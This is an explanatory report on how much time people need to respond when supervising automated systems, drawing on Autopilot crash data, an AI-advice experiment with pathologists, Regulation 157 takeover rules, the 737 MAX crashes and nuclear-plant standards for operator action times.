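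NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports on 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 that investigators studied in detail. In 143 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 of these, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
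|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds. That was enough time for distracted drivers in Gold's experiment to start braking or steering with nearly 3 seconds to spare, but they had an alarm. The investigators also had suitable data on what drivers did in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent of these, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78 per cent the same was true of steering.

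These figures do not show how often people using Autopilot miss a hazard, because the sample excludes drivers who looked up and braked in time to avoid a crash. NHTSA also reports the visibility times separately from the drivers' responses, so we cannot tell how many of the drivers who had 10 seconds or more braked late. Still, if a hazard was visible for that long before the crash, the driver was almost certainly not watching.

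In Tempe, the alert came far too late to help, and Autopilot often gave drivers little help either. According to Fortune (2022), earlier NHTSA documents showed that, on average, the system gave up control less than a second before impact, although drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles for about eight seconds. The cases therefore contrast only partly. The Uber operator would probably also have had time if she had been watching, and some of the Tesla drivers had too little time even if they were watching. The Tesla data also show that many ordinary drivers failed to use time they clearly had.

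Many of these drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, according to Fortune. The car checked for this, but drivers can do it without looking at the road. NHTSA also criticised Autopilot for switching off automatic steering when a driver adjusted the wheel, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. In the other manufacturers' cars that the agency tested, the system resumed by itself after an adjustment.

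Turning off the automatic steering could also be dangerous in itself. In 55 of the crashes, the driver appeared to have overridden it without realising, while the cruise control maintained the car's speed. In 43 of these, the crash came within 5 seconds. Nobody was steering, and the time left to avoid a crash was already running out before the driver knew to act.

Tesla recalled all cars with Autopilot in December 2023 to strengthen the controls that keep drivers attentive. NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024 and said that foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem.

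### Wrong decisions made in time

A person who checks an AI system's advice under a deadline may have all the information they need but too little time to think about it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the clearest recent experiment on this, found that time pressure made experts rely more on an AI system but did not make them accept its wrong advice more often.

The 28 participants were nearly all pathologists, and most had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Doctors need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when a sample contains too few tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system, which was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, they judged half the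 images against a 10-second countdown.

| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored it, 1 = adopted its answer) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements that changed to wrong ones after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

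The countdown made the experts less accurate when they worked alone, although the effect was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. With the AI's help, the loss of accuracy was smaller and could have been due to chance. The experts were more accurate with the AI and a countdown than with neither, but the round with the AI always came second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

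The increase in reliance was statistically significant but small. If an expert working alone would answer 20 per cent and the AI's answer were 40, a reliance of 0.48 would give a final answer of 29.6 per cent, and a reliance of 0.54 would give 30.8. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

Correct judgements turned into wrong ones equally often with and without the countdown, in about 7 per cent of all judgements made with AI. But with so few cases, the experiment could have missed a rise from 7 to 10 per cent. The 7 per cent is also hard to interpret. Rosbach and colleagues counted a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25 per cent threshold, and compared it with one the same person had made at least two weeks earlier. An expert whose estimates vary a little from day to day could therefore cross the threshold without being swayed by the AI.

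Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the countdown made these mistakes worse, because the average error rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. They did not test the difference statistically, and it could easily be chance, since each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely. An earlier report of the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), found that reliance in these cases also rose, from 0.58 to 0.65, but that result is limited by the same small numbers.

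Other research is divided on whether time pressure increases reliance at all. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much people depend on AI, cites "robust evidence" that it does. Its researchers used this effect to test their measure, giving 20 people one hour for coding tasks and another 20 people four hours, and expecting the one-hour group to score higher. But Rosbach and colleagues cite one experiment in which people relied more on automation under time pressure (Rice and colleagues, 2008) and another in which they relied on it less (Rieger and Manzey, 2022).

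Whether people see the AI's advice before or after making their own decision may explain some of the disagreement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on AI advice in emergency medicine, describes earlier work in which people who had already made a decision were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when they had more time. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people with less time moved less far from the AI's initial answer. In both cases, people in a hurry stayed close to the first answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. If that is right, time pressure is most dangerous when the system makes a proposal first and the person only has to approve it.

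Extra time does not guarantee better judgement. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer to wrong AI advice more often. The increase in deference was only a trend, and the experiment varied the stakes rather than the deadline. Still, the result suggests that people can spend longer on a decision without checking the advice any better.

### The Patriot shootdowns

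During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot air and missile defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado in March, killing both crew members, and an American F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

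The crew met their deadline, and the aircraft would probably have survived if they had been slower. They had a minute, which is far longer than a driver gets, but they had little to check the computer's classification against. They had no direct link to their headquarters, and their training had not taught them to spot false alarms.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and reported in 2005 that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system.

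We cannot tell from the shootdowns how much time pressure contributed, because several things went wrong at once. The Tornado's identification equipment probably failed, and the computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. A crew with five minutes and the same information might still have fired. But the case fits the experiments in that the crew saw the computer's answer first and had little time or means to question it.

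### What each failure calls for

More time does not help someone who is not watching. In 19 of the Tesla crashes, the hazard was visible for at least 10 seconds, and another 10 would have helped only if the driver had looked up. Such drivers need something to bring their attention back before a hazard appears. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The NTSB said only that these changes "begin to address" the problem, and did not report whether operators became more attentive.

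When an attentive person would still be too slow, the machine has to act by itself. Uber removed the one-second wait and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften the impact. It also changed the software to keep an object's past positions and allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. Most of the gain came from earlier detection, which would also have left time to warn the operator.

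An earlier alert does little to help someone who responds promptly but judges badly. Receiving their warning sooner would have helped the Patriot crew only if they could have used the extra time to check it. They needed another source of information and practice in recognising false alarms. In other settings, a person could record their own judgement before seeing the system's, so that they do not just repeat its advice when hurried, but this takes longer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment in which people under time pressure responded faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's recommendation first.

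## What deadlines do vehicle rules set?

SAE's "at least several seconds" does not specify an exact deadline, so regulators have had to set one. The best-known figure, 10 seconds, comes from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which many countries use to approve Level 3 systems for motorways. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must stop by itself, but it normally has to wait at least 10 seconds before it begins.

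The regulation does not guarantee the driver 10 seconds' warning of a hazard. A hazard may be 3 seconds away when the system detects it, and the system then has to handle it without the driver.

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021) applies to "automated lane keeping systems", which steer and control speed for long periods on roads without pedestrians or cyclists where a barrier separates the two directions of traffic. It originally covered only passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, which in practice limited it to traffic jams. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h.

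### Checking that someone can respond

The system must check that the driver is able to take over before a takeover is needed. It must issue a takeover request if the driver is out of the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also check for signs that the driver is awake and able to respond, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable and give a distinctive warning. If the driver does not react within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

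If a driver falls asleep immediately after passing the check, the system may take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15 seconds and then wait another 10 after the takeover request before it starts to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would cover almost 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. This is the slowest sequence the regulation allows, and a manufacturer can build a system that reacts much sooner. A delay this long would be acceptable only because the system is supposed to drive safely throughout.

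A driver can pass the check without knowing anything about the traffic, because someone reading a newspaper still blinks and moves their head. The check detects drivers who could not respond at all, such as those who are asleep or have climbed into the back, but it does little about slow responses from drivers who are awake and absorbed in something else.

### From the request to the stop

The timing of the request depends on its cause. For an event the system knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling off a lorry, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. It must do the same for any failure that stops it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

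| Time | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Start of the request | Show a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, shut off films and games on its own displays, and keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Step up the warning and add a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin the minimal risk manoeuvre and turn on the hazard lights |
| Normally at least 3 seconds into the manoeuvre | Begin a lane change, if the car can make one and needs to |
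| Standstill | Switch off the automated system and stay put until the driver acts |

In the minimal risk manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate from 130 km/h, it needs 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop. It also covers 361 metres during the 10-second wait before the manoeuvre, so the request for a planned exit at that speed has to come at least 524 metres before the exit. Braking half as hard would raise that total to 687 metres.

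The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down. Someone who responds after 12 seconds has missed the 10-second mark but can end the manoeuvre and drive on. If the car stops, the driver has to restart it before using the automated system again, which should discourage people from ignoring takeover requests.

Under the regulation, a driver who takes hold of the wheel in response to a takeover request must also be attentive before the system switches off. The system judges this by whether the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task. The system also switches off if the driver steers firmly enough, or brakes or accelerates with a hand on the wheel. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows down and issues a takeover request, but the system keeps steering.

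This is a better test than the driver's first deliberate input, which most experiments measure. But a glance at the windscreen takes only a moment, and the rules on switching off do not require the system to wait until the driver can hold the lane steadily, which took 35 to 40 seconds in Merat's study.

Once an automated lane keeping system is off, the car also may not switch automatically to cruise control or any other function that keeps driving it. This guards against what happened in some of the Autopilot crashes, where cruise control stayed on after the steering had switched off. The system may reduce its steering support gradually to help the driver adjust, and automatic emergency braking has to stay on.

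### Why the 10 seconds is not a time to collision

The opening example shows the difference. The car is travelling at 100 km/h and is 7 seconds from the lane closure when the alarm sounds. If the system only waited for the driver, the 10 seconds would run out 3 seconds after the car reached the cones.

Regulation 157 avoids this by requiring the system to be able to stop behind a blocked lane at any operating speed. The system must keep driving during the takeover request, including braking for anything in the way. If the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it has to start braking about 3.5 seconds after the alarm. A driver who responds after 3 seconds takes over just before the braking starts, and one who needs 6 seconds finds the car already braking.

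The sensors may not reach 10 seconds ahead. The 2021 version of the regulation required them to detect road users at a distance of at least 46 metres, which a car at 60 km/h covers in 2.8 seconds. That is too little time for most takeovers, but the car can still stop within that distance, because braking from 60 km/h at 5 metres per second squared takes 28 metres.

For closer hazards, the regulation requires the system to carry out an "emergency manoeuvre" when it can no longer avoid a collision by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. The system must brake as hard as necessary, up to the car's full capacity, and may swerve if that is at least as safe. Unless the driver switches it off, it continues the manoeuvre until the danger has passed, without handing control to the driver, and then carries on driving.

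The rule for vehicles that cut in gives an idea of how little time this can involve. The system must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle moving into its lane if

time to collision > closing speed ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35

with the closing speed in metres per second and the times in seconds. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared uses up the first part of this time while it slows to the other vehicle's speed. The remaining 0.35 seconds leaves a little time before the braking takes effect. The other vehicle must also hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

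If the car is closing at 36 km/h (10 metres per second), the formula gives 1.18 seconds, so the system must cope with a vehicle that cuts in only that far ahead in time. This is less than half the time the average driver in the experiments took to respond to an alarm. In other situations, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

Uber's test car in Tempe would have failed these requirements. It waited a second after recognising the emergency, and it would not brake hard just to soften an impact. Under Regulation 157, an emergency manoeuvre is meant to avoid a collision or reduce its severity. The comparison is imperfect because the Uber car was a prototype on an ordinary city road, where the regulation would not have allowed an automated lane keeping system to operate.

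Leaving emergencies to the system also limits the driver's power to override it. The regulation's introduction says the driver can do so "at any time", but the detailed rules let the system delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre, and let it weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision. These exceptions make sense when a driver wakes up and wrenches the wheel towards a lorry, but they could hinder a driver who is reacting to something the sensors have missed.

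### When the system cannot wait

The 10-second wait applies only if the system can keep driving for that long. After a severe failure, the car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately and brake harder than usual. Severe failures include losing power, brakes or tyre pressure, or the breakdown of an essential part such as the system's control unit. Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures would trigger an immediate stop.

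The failure of one sensor does not count as severe unless something else also makes the system unsafe. So if a single radar unit fails, the car should normally issue a takeover request and still be able to drive for the full 10 seconds. In effect, the manufacturer has to build in enough backup equipment for the car to do this.

After a severe failure, the system may be unable to meet the regulation's requirements, but it must still "aim at" a safe transfer to the driver. This is the weakest part of the arrangement because the driver gets no minimum time when the car is least able to help, and much is left to the manufacturer, which chooses the strategy, and the testing body, which assesses it.

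### Where the figure comes from

The regulation's provisions on takeover requests don't give a reason for the 10-second figure or refer to any experiment. There is no known empirical basis for choosing 10 seconds over, say, 8 or 15.

Ten seconds is defensible as a time limit for a first response. It is more than three times the average takeover time in Zhang's collection of studies, and few drivers facing a hazard would need longer. But ten seconds looks too short for regaining full control of the car.

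A longer wait would not always be safer. It would help a driver who is putting a laptop away, but if the driver has had a stroke, it would only keep the car moving for longer with nobody able to take over. The right length also depends on where the car will stop. Stopping early adds little risk on a motorway with a wide shoulder, but in a tunnel or a fast lane it may be worth waiting for the driver for as long as the system can keep driving.

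Yet the minimum is the same at 20 km/h as at 130 km/h, whether the driver has been watching the road or writing emails. The regulation does shorten one kind of delay by requiring the car's own displays to shut off when the request begins, but this doesn't affect a phone or newspaper the driver is holding.

Since 10 seconds is a minimum, a manufacturer may wait longer where the road ahead allows it. Other rules leave the length open. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) defines a takeover request as a demand that the person in charge assume control by the end of a "transition period", but the definition does not fix its length.

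### Level 2 rules measure inattention

Level 2 systems come under Regulation 171, also from the United Nations, which covers "driver control assistance systems". These systems help with steering and speed, but the driver remains responsible for the driving at all times, so the driver may never wait for a request to take over.

The timers in Regulation 171 therefore measure how long the driver has not been paying attention, and the car warns the driver when this has gone on too long, even if the road is empty. Under Regulation 157, by contrast, the 10 seconds start when the system needs help, and the driver may legitimately have been looking away until then.

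A Level 2 timer can limit how long a driver is inattentive before a hazard appears, but it cannot guarantee the driver any time to respond. A driver who looks away for 4 seconds at 100 km/h travels 111 metres without seeing the road. If a broken-down lorry comes into view during those 4 seconds and the sensors miss it, a timer set to 5 seconds will not have warned the driver.

### The new UN rules

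Regulation 157 covers only one kind of motorway system. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for two much broader sets of rules on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. The two sets have largely the same technical content but different legal effects.

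Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. A vote for the regulation does not change any member's national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that each member is expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and can give the UN written notice if it decides it cannot do so.

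Draft Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It has not taken effect, although some reports say it did in July. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, around the end of January 2027.

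Both texts separate systems that need a fallback user from those that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle security software, the system must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control, and the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" if there is no user or the user does not respond. This is the new term for the safer state that a minimal risk manoeuvre is meant to reach.

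Neither AUTOCRYPT's account nor the summaries of the drafting documents that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) publishes mention a fixed number of seconds for the handover. The full texts may still set one, but its absence would fit their general approach. Japan's representative explained in a session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its "safety case" and monitoring after sale. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

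Under such an approach, the manufacturer has to show that its users have enough time. This could produce better deadlines than a uniform 10 seconds, because a system for slow traffic could have a different deadline from one for fast motorways. It also makes the quality of the manufacturer's tests much more important, since a company that tests only alert young employees would probably set its deadlines too short.

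The drafters have tried to address that problem in a separate guidance document. One proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, is that test users should reflect the range of people likely to use the system rather than being only engineers. The proposal also encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants with calculations. However, a companion proposal on testing the fallback response replaced references to user numbers and statistical methods with a request that manufacturers explain their choice of scenarios.

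Other proposals concern what the user needs to know. One would have the car continuously present the information needed to take over, for example through coloured lighting or the dashboard. Another defines where the user should have looked before taking control: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instruments. Depending on the system and the situation, a look at one of these areas may be enough. In Gold's experiment, most drivers changed lanes without looking over their shoulder, and a rule requiring only one look through the windscreen would still have allowed them to take control.

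The guidance could also settle how well a vehicle with a fallback user must be able to stop on its own. The standards body SAE International proposes in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that systems with and without a fallback user should both aim to stop in a safe, lawful place when they leave the conditions they can handle. Under that reading, the manufacturer of a Level 3 car could not use the presence of a fallback user to excuse a poor automatic stop. The drafting group has not fully worked out how fallbacks would differ between the two types of system, and it left an explanation of one related provision for a later phase.

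The guidance is still a draft. The working party responsible for it asked in September for a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). That is about two months after Regulation 185 could enter into force. The drafters have also postponed rules on handovers from an automated system to driver assistance instead of to full manual driving. Regulation 157 already forbids automatic handovers of this kind, because drivers may not realise how much of the driving task has returned to them.

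China's mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, applies from July 2027. Much like Regulation 157, it requires Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is able to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's corresponding national rules were based on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

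### Who still sells Level 3 cars

Rules for Level 3 have expanded while several manufacturers have pulled back from it. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under Regulation 157 in December 2021, for Drive Pilot, a system that at first worked only up to 60 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with a similar option on its 7 Series. In January 2026, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes-Benz would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs. BMW has also retreated from Level 3. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, developed a system but shelved it before launch. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the reasons were high costs, technical challenges and doubts about demand.

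Cost and demand are the main reasons given in these accounts. Handover may have contributed indirectly to both, though nobody has measured how much. Regulation 157 allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, which requires sensors to the side and rear as well as in front. Building a car that can do this when the driver doesn't respond is more expensive. The cheaper alternative works only in slow traffic, and the driver must still stay awake, belted in and ready to respond. Many buyers may not think that is worth several thousand euros when a Level 2 system already does most of the steering.

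Liability is another plausible reason, because a manufacturer that lets drivers look away from the road takes on more of the risk in a crash. It is hard to tell how much this influenced the decisions, since companies have more reason to talk about prices than about lawsuits.

General Motors announced in October 2025 that it would offer "eyes-off" driving from 2028, starting with an electric Cadillac, and Ford has announced a Level 3 system for the same year. In December 2025, China approved its first two Level 3 models for use on certain roads, one from Changan at up to 50 km/h and one from BAIC at up to 80 km/h.

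The 10-second rule will not automatically apply to the American plans, because the United States is not party to the agreement behind Regulation 157. Unless American regulators act on the new global regulation before 2028, General Motors and Ford will largely decide how long drivers have to take over.

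## How do aviation, nuclear plants and stock exchanges allow for human response time?

Car makers that have to set their own handover deadlines can look at industries that have dealt with the problem for longer. Aircraft makers assume a response time when they certify a design. Nuclear plants measure how long a task takes and compare that with the time available before it must be finished. Exchanges and trading firms rely mainly on computers to stop trading, because a person would be far too slow.

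### Aviation assumes a response time

An aircraft maker has to classify each possible failure by how dangerous it would be, which depends partly on how the pilots respond. If the maker assumes that pilots will correct a failure promptly, the failure counts as less severe and the equipment involved has to meet less demanding standards.

Boeing made this assumption about MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, and it acted when either of two sensors showed the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again 5 seconds later.

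The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing expected pilots to respond if MCAS activated by mistake. Boeing assumed they would easily recognise the unwanted movement and take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls, without needing exceptional skill or strength. If the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure that includes flipping two switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed manufacturers to assume an immediate response. Boeing therefore classified the failure as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

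A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within 4 seconds, but that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator in 2012. The pilot had judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond, but the tests reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, not a faulty sensor, which would also have set off several other warnings. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

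On 29 October 2018, soon after Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta, MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down for 10 seconds. The crew reversed the movement, and MCAS repeated it. MCAS paused briefly while the flaps were out, then the cycle recurred more than 20 times in 6 minutes. The crew did not fully reverse the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They also reversed several movements before they realised what was happening and cut power to the motor, but they landed safely.

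On 10 March 2019, the captain of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to correct MCAS's first movement of the stabiliser about 12 seconds after it began and 3 seconds after it ended. After a second movement, the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, but the nose still tended to drop and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest they restored power about half a minute before the crash, probably to trim the aircraft. MCAS then moved the stabiliser again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

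The crews started to correct the movement fairly quickly, but they took much longer to work out that the stabiliser had failed. They had to interpret several warnings at once, and none indicated which procedure to use first. As in driving, the time to the first input was a poor measure of the time to regain control.

Better instructions did not solve the problem either. In November 2018 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual telling pilots to cut power to the motor and leave it off. In the Ethiopian crash four months later, the crew cut the power, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim.

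The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the agency to make Boeing and other manufacturers consider every warning a failure could set off whenever they assume that pilots will respond to it promptly. It also asked for tested methods of checking such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

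### The 35 seconds over New York

Investigators can also overlook response time when they judge a crew's actions after an accident. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

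Pilots later recreated the flight in Airbus's simulators in Toulouse. CBS News reported that the aircraft would have barely made it back to LaGuardia if the crew had turned round immediately. But the simulator pilots knew in advance what would happen and what they would do. In documents quoted by CBS News, the NTSB objected that the immediate turn did not account for the time needed to recognise the bird strike and decide what to do.

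The NTSB's final report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), describes a further simulation with a 35-second delay before the turn, which ended in a crash. This single run does not show exactly how long the crew could have waited and still reached an airport, but even with an immediate turn, only about half of the attempts to reach one succeeded. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave those on board the best chance of survival.

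Thirty-five seconds is much longer than a driver usually takes to brake, but Sullenberger had to choose between several airports and a river without knowing how far the aircraft could glide. Someone reviewing a late response in hindsight can easily overlook this kind of decision.

### Nuclear plants automate the first half hour

A fault usually takes longer to become dangerous in a nuclear plant than in an aircraft, and plant designers try not to rely on people at all during the first part of that time. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) tells inspectors to expect automatic protection against any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. The automatic system must also be able to cope for that long, for example by having enough cooling water that nobody has to start another pump.

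The half hour is meant to give operators time to find out what has happened. Power reactors are complex, and similar alarms can have different causes. ONR accepts that simpler nuclear facilities may justify a shorter period. It also allows operators to start safety systems earlier if they see the need, but the design should not let them cancel a correct automatic action.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 shows why. A valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically within minutes, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and quickly cut back the flow. The reactor would have been safer if they had done nothing, and part of its core melted.

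Regulators differ on when the 30 minutes start. ONR counts from when operators learn of the fault, whereas the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts from the event that caused it. If the alarm takes 4 minutes to sound, operators have 30 minutes under the British rule and 26 under the European one. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for work in the control room and 60 for work elsewhere in the plant, because people need time to get there.

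### Adding up the minutes

American nuclear plants have used a more detailed method to decide which actions they can leave to people. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the question in 1978, existing plants already relied on operators to respond to some faults, according to the NRC's *Item B-17*. The American Nuclear Society's standard ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), required designers to automate an action or redesign the system if operators could not respond within the time available.

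*A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) sets out the times in the 1994 edition, which are based on simulator measurements and are meant to cover 95 per cent of responses. In the table, n is the number of separate steps, such as turning a switch, in the action.

| How often the fault is expected | Diagnosis, in minutes | Action, in minutes | Total for one step |
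|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years of reactor operation | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

For a rare fault that takes three steps to correct, operators need 20 minutes to diagnose it and 8 to correct it, or 28 in all. If the fault must be corrected within 25 minutes, the designer has to automate the response. Rare faults get more time, presumably because operators have less experience of them and find them harder to recognise.

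The result depends heavily on how a plant classifies the fault. Lee and colleagues give the example of a break in a pipe that drains water from the reactor's cooling system. Several Korean plants classified it as a common fault but allowed 30 minutes to respond. The American design they were based on classified it as less common and allowed 10 minutes. Under the standard, the total would be 7 or 14 minutes, depending on the category. Lee and colleagues, who worked for a company that designs nuclear plants, argued that 30 minutes was too cautious, but accepted that someone would first have to check whether the standard suited the Korean plants.

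The evidence behind the standard is also hard to assess. In 1995 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety opposed relying on it because the committee could not review its technical basis, according to a later letter published by the NRC. The American Nuclear Society reaffirmed the current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), in 2024. This edition also covers how plants should validate and track their time requirements.

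### Demonstrating a margin

During a fire, nuclear plant operators may have to go to a distant room and work a valve or an electrical breaker by hand. In *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007), the NRC asks plants to test how long such actions take. The report calls an action feasible if people can complete it in time, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown only that the action is feasible.

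The analysis follows a timeline. It starts at T0, when the first sign of fire appears. At T1 the crew has confirmed the fire and found its location. At T2 the operators have finished the action and checked that it worked. T3 is the latest time at which the action would still keep the plant safe. An action is feasible if T2 comes before T3. For it to be reliable,

T2 + margin ≤ T3

with all times counted from T0. The plant works out T3 from the behaviour of the fire and the reactor, and takes T1 and T2 from a demonstration. The NRC wants a randomly chosen crew to do the demonstration, without extra preparation, and to fetch its tools and protective equipment from where they are normally kept.

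The margin covers what a demonstration cannot reproduce, such as smoke, a jammed door, a slower crew, or a mistake that someone has to correct. To find out how large it should be, the NRC asked six experts in 2004 to consider an example where a fire threatens a plant's cooling water. The experts started with a demonstration time of 24 minutes and estimated how long each step would take in a real fire.

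| Step | Demonstration, in minutes | Experts' estimates for a real fire |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and locate the fire | 5 | 5 |
| Bring two operators to the control room and brief them | 3 | 3 to 5 |
| Travel to two other rooms | 4 | 4 to 7 |
| Switch to the backup cooling system | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Pull three breakers | 3 | 4.5 to 6 |
| Close a valve by hand | 4 | 5 to 14 |
| Go to another room and open a breaker | 3 | 3 to 7 |
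| Check the result | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Total for each expert | 24 | 28 to 46 |

After working through this and other examples, the experts agreed on a margin of at least 100 per cent. The action in the table would then need 48 minutes, slightly more than the most pessimistic expert's estimate. If the plant could cope for only 40 minutes, the action would be feasible but would not have enough margin. The plant could use more staff or store equipment closer to where staff need it, then repeat the demonstration. If that failed, the plant would need another solution, such as a fire barrier.

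Doubling the time rests on the judgement of six experts, five of them NRC staff. The NRC had looked for data but found none it could use. It dropped its plan to put the margin into a rule, and presents the factor of two only as an illustration. The timeline is more useful than the factor because it requires a plant to state which parts it has measured and which are guesses.

Analysts still use the NRC's definitions. Choi, Kang and Jung (2024), for example, applied them to a Korean plant and interviewed operators to find out how long actions take. Interviews are cheaper than demonstrations, but the NRC warns that operators can overestimate their own speed.

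### Exchanges stop trading automatically

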